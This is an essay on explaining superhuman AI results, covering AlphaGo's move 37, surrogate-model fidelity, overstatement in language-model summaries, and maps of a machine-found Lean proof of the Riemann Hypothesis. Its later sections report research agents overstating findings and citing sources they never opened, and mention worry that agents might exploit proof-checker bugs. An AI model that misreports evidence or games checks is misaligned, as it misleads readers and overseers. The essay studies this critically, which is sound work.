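# Explaining AI results that exceed human analysis: interfaces, false accounts and tests

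## What makes a machine's answer hard to explain

AI systems now produce correct mathematical proofs, game moves and scientific findings that people cannot follow unaided. A *superhuman output* is a result that people could not have produced, or cannot follow, with the time and knowledge they have. An *explanation interface* is whatever is used to explain such a result to a reader, which may be a text, a picture, an interactive document, a set of examples or a dialogue. How well an interface can work depends on why the result is hard to follow, and the reasons differ between results.

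### Move 37

A move in the board game Go is a clear example. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to surround more territory. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from DeepMind, played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles. On move 37 of the second game AlphaGo played a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally next to one of the opponent's. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes David Silver, who was there with the DeepMind team, on why this shocked people: Go players learn very young to play a shoulder hit on the third or fourth line from the edge, and AlphaGo played it on the fifth. In *From games to biology and beyond* (2026), DeepMind's co-founder Hassabis recalled that professional commentators first thought the move was a mistake. About a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed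 it, and AlphaGo won the game.

Marc Lanctot, who had helped build the program, was watching in London with a group of colleagues that included its designers. According to his account in Dharna and colleagues, the colleague narrating the game suddenly stopped, and the group then spent an hour or two guessing at the program's intentions, "discussing and rationalizing what AlphaGo's plan was or could be."

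A Go player would want an explanation to cover what the stone does on the fifth line, how it fits with the stones already on the board, and in which other positions the same idea would work. An engineer might instead want to know what happened inside the program to rank this point above all the others. A prior question is whether the move was any good, since AlphaGo might have won in spite of it.

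### Four sources of difficulty

AlphaGo's successor AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi from the rules alone, by playing against itself. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, a study of its chess, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) name three possible sources of superhuman ability: raw computing power, new ways of reasoning over knowledge people already have, and knowledge people do not have. An answer's length can also make it hard to explain, which matters little for a single move in a board game but a great deal in mathematics.

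Sheer calculation is the oldest of the four. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, evaluated 200 million positions per second, according to Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Player*. A move found by such a search need not involve any idea that a club player lacks. It may be best only because every alternative fails, each to a different reply, in which case the full justification is the whole tree of replies. A person can check one branch by playing it out on a board, but there may be no shorter reason that covers all of them.

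A machine's answer can be hard to explain because it combines familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. In one position from Schut and colleagues, a grandmaster wanted to develop White's bishop to e3, a natural move. AlphaZero first puts the bishop on g5, which provokes Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and only then retreats it to e3. The purpose of the detour becomes clear only a few moves later, when White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, nine points of material for six by the usual count, and continues developing pieces. White stands better because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king vulnerable; without the pawn there, White would be lost. Chess players have long known about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but they did not expect to find the two together here, or to see a queen sacrificed for a long-term gain.

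In poker, similarly, the program Libratus beat top professionals in 2017 partly by making enormous overbets, sometimes about $10,000 into a pot of $100 or $200. Strong players knew of such bets and associated them with bad play. Noam Brown, who led the Libratus team, describes in Dharna and colleagues how the team gave the professionals a log at the end of each day of every hand the program had held, information poker players almost never get. They still lost. The log was a complete record of the program's play, but the professionals had to work out for themselves when an overbet is sound.

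Ideas that people lack altogether are harder to illustrate, because an example that a reader can follow is already becoming a human idea. The best candidates come from Go, where players have worked out standard sequences for the corners of the board, called joseki, over centuries. Silver recounts that AlphaGo Zero, a version that learned without human games, rediscovered the human joseki during 40 days of training and then began to drop some of them in favour of its own, which nobody had seen. Professionals now study and play these. Whether a new joseki is a new idea or a new arrangement of old ones is partly a matter of taste. Schut and colleagues concede that any description in ordinary language will make a new concept resemble existing ones, because the words already refer to existing concepts. They call both new ideas and new arrangements "superhuman knowledge" and do not try to separate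 them.

Length can also make an answer hard to explain, even though each line may be ordinary. Most of the material behind a calculated chess move is in the discarded alternatives, but in a long proof it is in the answer itself. Proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics in which a computer checks every step, can be so long that no one will read them. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, November 2026) certified as correct the 17-million-line, AI-found proof of this 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Reading it at ten seconds a line would take more than five years without sleep.

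### The sets M and H

Schut and colleagues draw two overlapping circles. One, H, contains humans' concepts, their knowledge and the abilities these make possible. The other, M, contains the same things for a machine. The overlap, M∩H, holds what both have, while H−M holds what only people have and M−H what only machines have. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, describes the circles in terms of what each side can represent, because it treats representations as the basis of knowledge and ability.

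The overlap is surprisingly large. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath and colleagues (2022) could read many human chess concepts off AlphaZero's network with good accuracy, although the program was trained without human games and was not rewarded for human-like play. A plausible chess example from H−M is the habit of exploiting an opponent who is tired or short of time, which AlphaZero's training gave it no reason to learn.

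The region that matters most here is M−H, and Schut and colleagues give move 37 as its prominent example. M−H as the paper defines it includes new connections between existing concepts, so move 37 can belong there even though shoulder hits and stones on the fifth line are old. The new element was the judgement that this shoulder hit was worth playing in this position. Rarity alone does not put a move outside H. Google, DeepMind's parent company, estimated the chance of a human playing move 37 at 1 in 10,000, and gave the same figure for move 78 in the fourth game, which Lee played and which beat AlphaGo.

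The boundary between M and H also moves as people learn. AlphaGo Zero's joseki were in M−H until professionals learned them, and are now in the overlap. Schut and colleagues sought the same kind of transfer by trying to teach AlphaZero's chess concepts to four grandmasters. They criticize most research on the inner workings of AI for instead trying to fit M into what people already know.

Two of the four difficulties do not appear in the picture. A reader may understand every concept used in a ten-million-line proof, or every concept needed to refute each branch of a chess search, and still be unable to grasp the whole. This reader already has the ideas and needs the material organised, especially with *drill-down*, the ability to move from a summary to the detail beneath it, as far as the original output. But an interface that only shortens and arranges the output will do little for a reader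 who lacks the idea the result depends on.

### Explaining the result and explaining the process

*Explaining the result* means showing why an answer is right, however the model reached it. Go players began doing this for move 37, a shoulder hit, on the day of the game. AlphaGo had earlier played an odd "peep", a stone that threatens to cut two others apart, at a point when professionals would not. Kierulf (2016) argued in *AlphaGo Don’t Care* that the shoulder hit and one other stone made the peep work, and noted that AlphaGo ended up with ten points of territory there. The essay *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* adds that the shoulder hit had influence towards the centre and the north of the board, where Lee felt forced to defend. Six months later, the professionals Fan Hui, Gu Li and Zhou Ruiyang published detailed commentaries on all five games, as the American Go E-Journal (2016) reported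 in *DeepMind Publishes AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Commentaries After “Exhaustive Analysis”*.

Such explanations use Go terms, and they can be entirely correct even if nothing resembling "make the peep work" happened inside AlphaGo.

*Explaining the process* means showing how the model arrived at its answer. This is easy to do in outline. Google DeepMind describes two neural networks, a policy network that selects moves and a value network that predicts the winner. AlphaGo learned first from the games of human experts and then from games against itself. Hassabis explains that during play it considered only the most promising paths and took the one most likely to lead to a win. This account is accurate, but it applies equally to every move AlphaGo made, so it wouldn't tell a Go player why the stone belonged on the fifth line.

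There was a fair explanation of move 37, but it did not cover how the machine arrived at the move. The available account of that process was true but did not explain this move. Explaining how the machine chose this particular move would require examining the networks themselves.

A neural network does arithmetic in a series of layers. Each layer takes in numbers from the layer before, combines them using weights set during training, and passes new numbers on. The numbers produced for a particular input are called *activations*. One late layer of AlphaZero has 16,384 of them for every chess position. Anyone with access to the program can print them all out, but they have no labels, so the printout doesn't explain the program's answer. Researchers therefore look for patterns in the activations. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, treat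 a layer's activations as a point in a space with one dimension per number. If inputs with some feature land on one side of this space and inputs without it land on the other, the direction from one side to the other can represent the feature. A *concept*, meaning a reusable unit of knowledge, often corresponds to such a direction.

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, often write out a passage of reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. A person can read it, but it is also output, produced by the model's activations. Whether the written steps match the computation that led to the answer has to be established in each case. AlphaGo wrote no such reasoning. Dharna and colleagues point out that newer models can justify their actions in English. If AlphaGo had been able to, the people in the room in London would presumably have stopped guessing, but they would have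 had to decide whether to believe its explanation.

Two easily confused terms help describe that problem. *Faithfulness* is how closely an account of the process matches what the model computed. *Plausibility* is how convincing an account is to its reader, whether or not it is faithful. Hassabis's description of move 37 as a display of incredible foresight is a highly plausible account of the process. The evidence for it is that the stone proved useful about a hundred moves later, but this could have happened without anything in the program having represented that use in advance. The value network may have favoured the position on general grounds, and the later fight may have happened to spread towards the stone. We cannot tell from the game record alone which explanation is correct.

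### Checking and understanding

*Legibility* is how easily a person can follow an output and check it. It covers both checking that an answer is right and understanding why, well enough to use the reason elsewhere. These two abilities often go together in human work. Schut and colleagues include something close to the second in their definition of a concept, which requires that a learner who has acquired one can apply it to a task the learner has not seen before.

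The proof checker Lean can verify a proof that nobody understands. It checks every step, so a mathematician who trusts it and has confirmed that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem knows that the theorem is true. The reason it is true may remain unclear for years.

Move 37 is nearly the reverse. Many Go players felt that they understood it within days, but it was hard to check. The final score shows who won, but not whether any one of the game's 211 moves was good. According to *Stonefight at the Goke Corral*, the move did not win the game, and expert commentators had Lee ahead for several stretches afterwards. AlphaGo's own evaluation reportedly showed it with a steady advantage over the closing phase. The essay raises the question of who, apart from AlphaGo, could verify the commentators' opinions. Three years later, AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) provided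 another check by running the game through KataGo, a newer engine. KataGo would have made one other exchange of moves first and then played the same shoulder hit. This is decent evidence that the move was good, but it comes from a similar kind of program and doesn't explain why the move was good.

Someone who can neither check an answer nor understand it has only the system's record to go on. Although AlphaGo lost the fourth of its five games, its four wins were reason enough to take its strange moves seriously. *Appropriate reliance* means accepting a system's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. But a player cannot use a good overall record to decide which of the strange moves to reject.

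## What a shortened explanation leaves out

A good overall record is a weak guide to the quality of a shortened explanation, just as it is to the quality of a single strange move. Anyone who explains a long or intricate result has to leave most of it out. Researchers often judge the shortened explanation by how well it matches the model on average, but it can score very well and still omit everything the expert did not already know.

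### Fidelity and size

One common way to explain a complicated model is to build a simpler one that imitates it. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, discusses LIME, a widely used tool of this kind. To explain why a model rejected a loan application, LIME fits a linear equation, simple enough to work through with pen and paper, to the model's behaviour on similar applications. It then shows which features weighed most, such as the applicant's debt-to-income ratio.

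The *fidelity* of such an explanation is the proportion of cases x in which its output, e(x), equals the model's output, b(x). Adding terms and conditions usually raises fidelity but makes the explanation longer. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that a perfectly faithful and complete explanation would equal the original model. Fleisher adds that if a simple model matched a complicated one in every case, nobody would need the complicated one. In practice, Sullivan (2024) reports in *SIDEs*, Lakkaraju and colleagues found in 2019 that the best method they tested only approached 85% agreement with the model.

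Two programs can give the same answers for different reasons, so even perfect agreement with the model would not show that an explanation captures the model's reasons. Sullivan therefore considers a stricter test, which removes from the input everything the explanation treats as irrelevant and runs the model again. If the model still rejects the loan, the explanation has not left out anything that decided this case.

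A short rule can imitate a model with high fidelity and still leave out everything the model does better than a human expert. Suppose a radiologist and a model each examine 100 scans and decide whether to recommend a biopsy. The radiologist recommends one for any lump wider than 10 millimetres. The two agree on 95 scans. The other five show smaller lumps that the model flags and the radiologist would leave alone, and all five turn out to be cancers. A researcher looking for a short rule that imitates the model might then arrive at the radiologist's own rule, which has 95% fidelity because it matches the model on 95 of the 100 scans. That rule doesn't explain how the model identified the five cancers the radiologist would have missed.

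Suppose the researcher also tries two other rules. One adds small lumps with a ragged edge, which catches four of the five cancers but also flags eight lumps that the model does not. The other adds the five disputed scans by number.

| Invented rule: biopsy if the lump is... | Scans matched, of all 100 | Scans matched, of the disputed five |
|---|---|---|
| wider than 10 mm | 95 | 0 |
| wider than 10 mm, or ragged | 91 | 4 |
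| wider than 10 mm, or on one of the five listed scans | 100 | 5 |

The radiologist could learn something only from the ragged-edge rule, even though it has the lowest fidelity. The list of scan numbers has perfect fidelity but doesn't help with the next patient.

In general, if the model and the expert disagree on a share d of cases, a summary with fidelity f is certain to capture some of the disagreement only when f is greater than 1 − d. In the example, f must be above 95%. A summary with 97% fidelity misses three scans, so it must match the model on at least two of the disputed five. With 85% fidelity, a summary could miss every disputed case even if the model and the expert disagreed on 15% of them. The required fidelity is higher for a better expert, who disagrees with the model less often. If they disagree on one case in a hundred, only fidelity above 99% guarantees that the summary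 captures any of the disagreement.

AlphaZero shares so many concepts with people that a summary in familiar chess terms might predict most of its moves and still omit M−H, the concepts only the machine has. Researchers can avoid being misled by such a summary if they measure fidelity separately on the cases where the model and the expert disagree, provided someone has recorded the expert's answers.

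### When a falsehood is useful

Scientists simplify on purpose, often with good results. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure P, volume V and temperature T of n moles of gas, with R a constant. It ignores interactions between the molecules. A fuller equation accounts for them by multiplying the right-hand side by 1 + B(n/V) + C(n/V)² and so on, where B and C depend on the gas and its temperature. The extra terms are close to zero in a thin gas, where n/V is small, but at high pressure they are large enough that the simple law fails.

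Philosophers call a deliberate distortion of this kind an *idealisation*. Elgin (2022), in *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods*, argues that scientists should neglect such details because too much information hides the pattern. Potochnik, in *Idealization and Many Aims*, argues that understanding improves when a model distorts factors that make a real difference, but not one the researcher currently cares about. Fleisher recounts one of Potochnik's examples, a model of why vampire bats share blood with hungry neighbours. It assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. Real bats fit neither assumption, but the model shows how a habit of returning favours could spread.

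The same distortion can suit one purpose and not another. Sullivan uses the example of the London Underground map, which straightens the tunnels. This doesn't hinder a passenger changing trains, but it might mislead someone deciding whether to walk between two stations. In Sullivan's example of a failure, the Dutch health institute RIVM modelled the spread of nitrogen pollution in 2021. To save computation, RIVM treated nitrogen from roads as travelling only 5 kilometres, but nitrogen from farms as travelling much further. This shifted blame from highways to farms, and the institute later dropped the simplification.

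These cases suggest testing a shortened explanation by asking whether the omission changes the conclusions its reader will draw. The writer lists what the reader is likely to conclude or do after reading the short version, then checks each item against the full result. The gas law passes this test for an engineer working with thin gases but fails for one designing a high-pressure tank. The Dutch model failed for anyone deciding which polluters should cut back. In the invented example, the 10-millimetre rule is a fair account of the model for a hospital manager estimating how many biopsies to expect, but not for the radiologist who wants to know what the model has detected.

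Fleisher and Sullivan disagree about how well idealisation defends tools like LIME. Critics object that these tools give rationalisations, since their simple equations work differently from the model and sometimes give different results. Fleisher replies that the gas law also misdescribes gases but still helps people understand them. Fleisher argues that a good idealisation makes things simple enough to grasp, marks factors that make no difference, and focuses attention on a particular causal pattern, and that LIME can do all of this. Sullivan answers that a method can aim at a good idealisation without achieving one, and judges that LIME and similar methods often fail.

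Fleisher is right that a mismatch alone does not disqualify an explanation. But the 10-millimetre rule is also simple, sets aside everything except width, and picks out a real pattern in the model's behaviour, and we cannot tell from these virtues whether the pattern is the one the reader needed.

Readers of superhuman outputs are also in a worse position than physicists, who know that molecules interact and so recognise what is false in the ideal gas law. Someone reading a summary of a proof or model that nobody fully understands lacks the knowledge to recognise what the summary gets wrong. *Explaining Explanations* (2018) calls it "fundamentally unethical" to use a simplified description to increase trust when users cannot understand its limitations.

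### Results with no known short explanation

For some results, there may be no good choice of what to leave out of a short explanation. Chess endgame tablebases are the clearest candidates. A tablebase is a complete table of the positions that can arise with only a few pieces left. A program starts from every possible checkmate and works backwards one move at a time, marking the positions from which a player can force a position already marked. The finished table shows whether each position is won, lost or drawn, and often the number of moves to mate. Tablebases now cover more than 400 trillion positions, with up to seven pieces including the kings. Some of the wins take over 500 moves of perfect play. The table gives the best move each time but no plan, and even a strong player would struggle to explain the purpose of most of the moves.

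Perfect play can sometimes be explained. A king and rook can force mate against a lone king in at most 16 moves. Beginners learn to do it by using the rook to confine the king to a smaller and smaller area. Their method wastes moves, but it always wins, so it passes the test for a reader who wants to win and doesn't mind taking longer. No comparably loose method is known for the 500-move wins.

A counting argument shows that some things cannot have short descriptions. There are 2ⁿ strings of n binary digits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ strings that are more than ten digits shorter, so fewer than one in a thousand can have a description that short. A tablebase does have a short description, because the rules of chess and a fairly short program are enough to regenerate all of it. But running the program takes an enormous amount of computation, which a player at the board can't do. A useful explanation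 therefore has to be quick enough to apply as well as short enough to read.

A better concept can sometimes make an explanation both short and accurate. Suppose a king is chasing a lone enemy pawn that is heading for promotion. A player can count out the moves or picture a square with one side running from the pawn to its promotion square. If the king can step into the square, and nothing obstructs it, it catches the pawn. One geometric idea replaces a separate calculation for each position. People have found ways to explain harder endings too. Players long believed that a knight could often draw against two bishops, until Ken Thompson's tablebase showed in 1983 that the bishops generally win, in up to 66 moves. Chess writers have since described the win in stages.

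Someone may yet find a concept that shortens the explanation of a 500-move win. No general procedure can find the shortest description of an arbitrary object, so a failed search does not prove that a short explanation is impossible. But a concept that nobody has found yet does not help today's reader. If the writer knows no plan, it is better to say so than to invent one, because a player who followed an invented plan could easily throw away the win.

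### How language models overstate results

People increasingly get the short version of a scientific result from a language model. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) tested ten models on 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles, collecting 4,900 summaries. They checked whether the summaries broadened the original conclusions, for example by turning a finding about the patients in a trial into a claim about patients in general, changing a result from the past tense to the present, or turning a description into a recommendation.

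Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion of this sort, as did 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of those abstracts, 89 of LLaMA 3.3 70B's and 31 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. None of the three Claude models tested differed significantly from the original abstracts. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared some models with experts, who had summarised the 100 full articles for *NEJM Journal Watch*. The experts' summaries were not significantly broader than the articles, but the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'.

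Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies made the problem worse. It roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion, and ChatGPT-4o's count of such conclusions rose from 65 to 80.

The measure is partly grammatical, and some of the changes it flags are harmless. One summary was flagged as too broad because it said weight-loss surgery "is associated" with fewer cancers where the abstract had "was associated", a difference few readers would act on. A more worrying example is a summary about the diabetes drug dulaglutide. The original conclusion was that two weekly doses controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 turned this into a general statement that the drug is effective and safe for them. A doctor who read only the summary could conclude that the drug is safe, a claim the original conclusion did not include.

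Newer models also overstate. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) studied seven systems that search for sources and write long reports. For each main conclusion in a report, one program searched the cited documents for support while another searched for evidence that limited or contradicted it. A language model then scored the conclusion from 1 (no overstatement) to 5, with 3 or more counting as material overstatement. Every system materially overstated at least 22% of its conclusions on every set of questions. The rate was around half for Claude Opus 5.5 and 85–93% for Gemini Deep Research.

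The exact percentages are uncertain because, in a check on 73 conclusions, a human annotator agreed with only 62% of the scoring model's verdicts of material overstatement. The examples are still persuasive. One report claimed that combining three ways of saving computation would keep a very large model fast. Its sources supported each method in particular settings, but none had tested them together. A reader who checked the citations one by one would find some support for every part of the claim.

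Part of the cause was that the systems had not read most of their sources. GPT Luna 5.6 opened 19% of the documents it cited, and Claude Sonnet 5 opened only 2%. Singha Roy and colleagues then gave both systems the full documents and instructions to match each claim to its evidence. The share of materially overstated conclusions fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet. Providing only the documents or only the instructions reduced overstatement much less. Instructions can evidently help, even though they backfired earlier. But the models, the task and the wording had all changed, so it is hard to say why they worked this time.

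How broadly people interpret a shortened conclusion also depends on who is reading it. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) asked 432 people how widely conclusions such as "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events" applied, on a five-point scale from only the people studied to all people. For unqualified statements like this, psychologists' ratings were about 0.3 points below laypeople's, and biomedical researchers' were about 0.5 below. ChatGPT-5's ratings were 0.25 points above laypeople's, and DeepSeek-V3.1's were about 0.5 above. An expert may therefore approve a sentence that the public will interpret too broadly. A language model is a poor substitute for the expert in this task, because both models rated such statements as applying even more widely than laypeople did.

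The source texts may also be losing qualifications, and a summary can't preserve caution that its source lacks. *SciZoom* (2026) compared machine-learning abstracts from before and after language models came into wide use, and found that words such as "might" and "suggest" were 22.8% rarer in the later ones. The drop is consistent with models having helped write the later abstracts, but a before-and-after comparison can't establish the cause.

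All of these studies used texts that experts can read, so the researchers could detect the overstatement by comparing the summaries with the originals. With a superhuman output, there may be nobody who can make that comparison.

### Stating scope, listing exceptions and pairing explanations

The simplest remedy is to state where a result holds. "The drug lowered blood sugar in a 26-week trial" is hardly longer than "the drug lowers blood sugar". Peters and colleagues found that readers rated past-tense conclusions slightly more credible than unqualified ones, and conclusions with "might" or "the study suggests" slightly less credible. But when the researchers asked people which wording best reported a typical finding, 64% chose "this study suggests" and only 6% chose the unqualified version, which was ChatGPT-5's most frequent choice.

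Qualifications make a report longer. In Singha Roy and colleagues' experiment, the better-calibrated reports were 1.3 to 1.4 times as long as the originals. The extra length seems worthwhile when the added words change what a reader would do, and readers can reach other qualifications through drill-down.

Listing exceptions helps when there are few of them. In the invented example, the 10-millimetre rule becomes much more useful if the five disputed scans appear beside it, because the radiologist can look for what they have in common. But a complete list of omissions is rarely possible, and Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025) warn in *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* that it would overwhelm readers. They also warn that a disclaimer only narrows what readers should infer, without telling them anything more about the model.

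Xuan and colleagues propose pairing explanations so that each corrects the misunderstanding the other can cause. Suppose a model predicts a patient's risk of a heart attack. One explanation ranks the factors behind the prediction and puts cholesterol first, so the patient may decide that lowering cholesterol is enough. Another gives the smallest change that would alter the prediction, which might be lower blood pressure and more exercise. A patient who saw only this second explanation could conclude that cholesterol hardly matters. With both, the patient can see what drove the prediction and what would change it.

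Xuan and colleagues choose a pair of explanations by comparing how much information they share. They write H(Y) for the information in explanation Y and I(X;Y) for the information it shares with explanation X, so Y adds H(Y) − I(X;Y) for a reader who already has X. The overlap should be small but not zero, since readers struggle to connect explanations that have nothing in common. The methods for measuring these quantities in real explanations are still fairly loose, and Xuan and colleagues had not yet tested the pairs on users.

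Two explanations that both describe the model's typical behaviour may also differ in form and still omit the same five scans. It would be safer to choose a second explanation that covers the cases the first gets wrong. For the 10-millimetre rule, this would be the ragged-edge rule, shown with the cancer it misses and the eight lumps that it flags and the model does not.

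## Maps and layered documents for outputs too long to read

Nobody can read through millions of lines of proof the way a radiologist can look through the five scans that a short rule gets wrong. A reader of something that long needs a map that leads from a summary down to any line worth checking. Readers of the proof of the Riemann hypothesis made several such maps within days of its release in November 2026. The maps are all based on the same code, but a reader learns quite different things from each.

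### The proof and how people checked it

The zeta function, ζ(s), takes a complex number s and carries information about how the prime numbers are distributed. It is zero at every negative even number (−2, −4, −6 and so on), and these are called the trivial zeros. The Riemann hypothesis is that every other zero has real part ½. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI model, Claude. The proof also covers the corresponding statement for the Dirichlet L-functions, a related family.

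*A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) describes a proof released without a paper. There was a four-page note that gives the mathematics only in fragments, and an archive of Lean code with about 819,000 theorems and lemmas and virtually no comments. A prose version drafted with Claude had run past 250,000 pages, and Alpöge chose not to publish it. Nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the whole argument. According to *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, as a treemap*, the code came to 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. The average file is only 99 lines long, so the hard part for a reader is choosing which files to open.

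People could check the proof without reading it. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four grounds for confidence. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's community library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two separate tools confirmed that the code proves Mathlib's statement and not a similar-looking one. Several kernels also accepted the proof. A kernel is the small program that checks each logical step, so a false proof can be accepted only if the kernel has a fault.

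Such faults do occur. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls a spate of bugs in Lean's kernel and other checkers during 2026, as AI models became very good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of doing the proof. Breitner has not seen an agent try this unprompted, but wrote a new checker, con-leche, with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) timed con-leche on the whole proof at 3 minutes 15 seconds, using 64 processor threads.

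On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a rewritten proof of the same theorems. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* reports that the compact edition has about 76,000 lines and passed every check, and that the readable edition has about 300,000. At ten seconds a line, the compact edition would take nine days to read without sleep, compared with more than five years for the earlier proof, but a reader would still want to know where to start.

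### Building a map

Mapping such an object takes six steps: parsing the files, extracting the dependencies, grouping the pieces, labeling the groups, laying them out, and linking each item to its source. Every step involves choices that affect the map, but most of those choices aren't visible in the finished map.

Parsing means running a script over every file to record its name, length and contents. The count of those contents depends on the rule used. The treemap's script counts a declaration (a named definition or result) whenever a line starts with a keyword such as "theorem" or "def". Lean generates further declarations automatically, so the checker nanoda counted 1,484,729 of them.

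A dependency map can show which files import which, or which results each proof uses. Suppose a proof has four files. Main imports Bounds and Tables, and both of those import Sums. A map of imports connects all four. But Main may use a result from Bounds and nothing from Tables, in which case Tables could be removed without harming the proof, even if it held 800 of the 1,000 lines. Only a map of individual results, with a link wherever the proof of one uses another, would show this. A commenter on the forum Hacker News reported 204 files in the Riemann code that nothing referred to, but in the treemap's import data, every file except Main is imported by at least one other. The commenter may have been counting unused results.

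Even a map of results cannot show how much of a proof a rewrite could remove. Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, reports that a volunteer project, rh-trim, tried deleting everything the final theorem did not use. This would have saved at most about 8% of the code, because the theorem used nearly all of it, and the trimmed version never compiled. Sernau's rewriting then cut the code by more than 99%.

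The mapmaker next groups the pieces by directory, field of mathematics, or role in the argument. Reading all 175,187 files to label the groups would take too long, so mapmakers rely on file names, the names of definitions and results inside the files, or a language model's summary of those names. Names can mislead, however. A file called Lattice might be about regular grids of points or about a kind of ordered set, which are largely unrelated subjects.

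Layout gives each group a position, a size and a colour. Links to the source then let readers drill down to individual files. A reader can reach any file in the proof by choosing one of 21 items four times, since 21⁴ is 194,481. The links have to point to a fixed version because the code changes. Dehaye (2026), in *News from the front lines of AI disruption*, recounts that volunteers first cut the community's copy by about a fifth, and that the readable edition then replaced it. They merged more than 6,000 changes in a week, at up to 460 an hour. A link to the current version of a file could have stopped working within days. The treemap avoids this by loading its code from one saved version.

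### Where the code is and how the argument runs

A treemap fills a large rectangle with smaller ones whose areas are proportional to some quantity. In *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, as a treemap*, each rectangle is a file, and files from the same directory are grouped together. On a 1,920-by-1,080-pixel screen, a file covers about 12 pixels on average, so the reader has to zoom in. Clicking on a file opens its code. The reader can also search file names, highlight every file that mentions a term, and see which files have the most other files depending on them.

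The treemap shows where most of the code is, but a block's size is a poor guide to its importance. A large block may contain hard mathematics or a routine calculation written out many times. According to Jay, rh-trim's analysis found that the final argument takes up only 6.6% of the proof, while the rest builds the tools for it. Some of the code is repetition, and the treemap's page includes a chart of how much each file repeats the one before it. The compact edition shows how much size depends on the way Claude first wrote the code.

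The colours need more caution than the areas. A classifier predicts each file's field of mathematics from the names used in it, and its prediction agrees with a language model's reading of the file about half the time. If each file has one correct field, at least one of the two is wrong wherever they disagree. Their error rates therefore add up to at least about 50%, so one of them is wrong on at least about a quarter of the files. A reader can't tell from the map which one that is. Highlighting also doesn't distinguish a file that mentions a theorem in passing from the file that proves it.

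The illustrated atlas *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* starts from the argument instead of the files. It divides the proof into 14 components in four layers, and introduces them with a three-part summary:

1. The arithmetic part constructs certain sums over prime numbers and shows that they stay below x^(1/2+9ε), where ε is as small as one likes, at every point x of arbitrarily late windows from Y to Y^(3/2).
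2. The analytic part applies a Mellin transform, which turns a function of x into a function of s. A zero of the zeta function with real part above ½ would be incompatible with the bound, so there is none.
3. The nontrivial zeros are symmetric about the line with real part ½. A zero to the left would have a partner to the right, so they all lie on the line.

The atlas shows that almost all the difficulty is in the first part. A kernel separately checked that the bound implies the hypothesis, with the bound as an explicit assumption. A mathematician who knows classical analysis could therefore take the bound as given, study the second and third parts now, and leave the arithmetic for later. The treemap doesn't reveal this option, because the files for all three parts look alike.

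The atlas is also far more selective. It maps 107 declarations to their place in the code, while the archive contains some 819,000 theorems and lemmas. The mapmaker chose the 14 components, and another reader might divide the proof differently. The labels could also mislead, because the kernel checks the Lean code but not the English beside it. A link from a sentence about Galois representations to a line of code shows that the line exists, but someone still has to judge whether the sentence describes it correctly.

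### Counting fields of mathematics

Mathematicians have often said that proofs found with AI span more fields than human proofs do. Zador tried to show this visually in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*. With Claude's help, Zador clustered about 30,000 highly cited papers into 35 fields and drew each field as a circle, placing two fields close together if their papers often cite each other. A program then assigned each Lean file to a field based on the file's name and the names of the results inside. Zador compared five proofs, two found with AI and three found by people. The Riemann proof covered the most fields, 12, and had the highest share of links between steps that join two different fields, 29%.

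The 12 is an effective number of fields. It equals the actual number if a proof's steps are spread evenly across the fields, and is lower if they aren't. A standard formula for this is 1/Σpᵢ², where pᵢ is the share of steps in field i. A proof with half its steps in one field and a quarter in each of two others would score 1/(0.25 + 0.0625 + 0.0625), or about 2.7. The Riemann proof must therefore have steps in at least 12 of the fields on the map, and probably in more.

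By the same formula, two steps picked at random from this proof would lie in different fields with probability 1 − 1/12, or 92%. Only 29% of the actual links cross fields, so most steps build on others in their own field. Part of this difference is automatic, because all the steps in a file get the same field, but it still suggests that the sorting reflects real structure in the proof.

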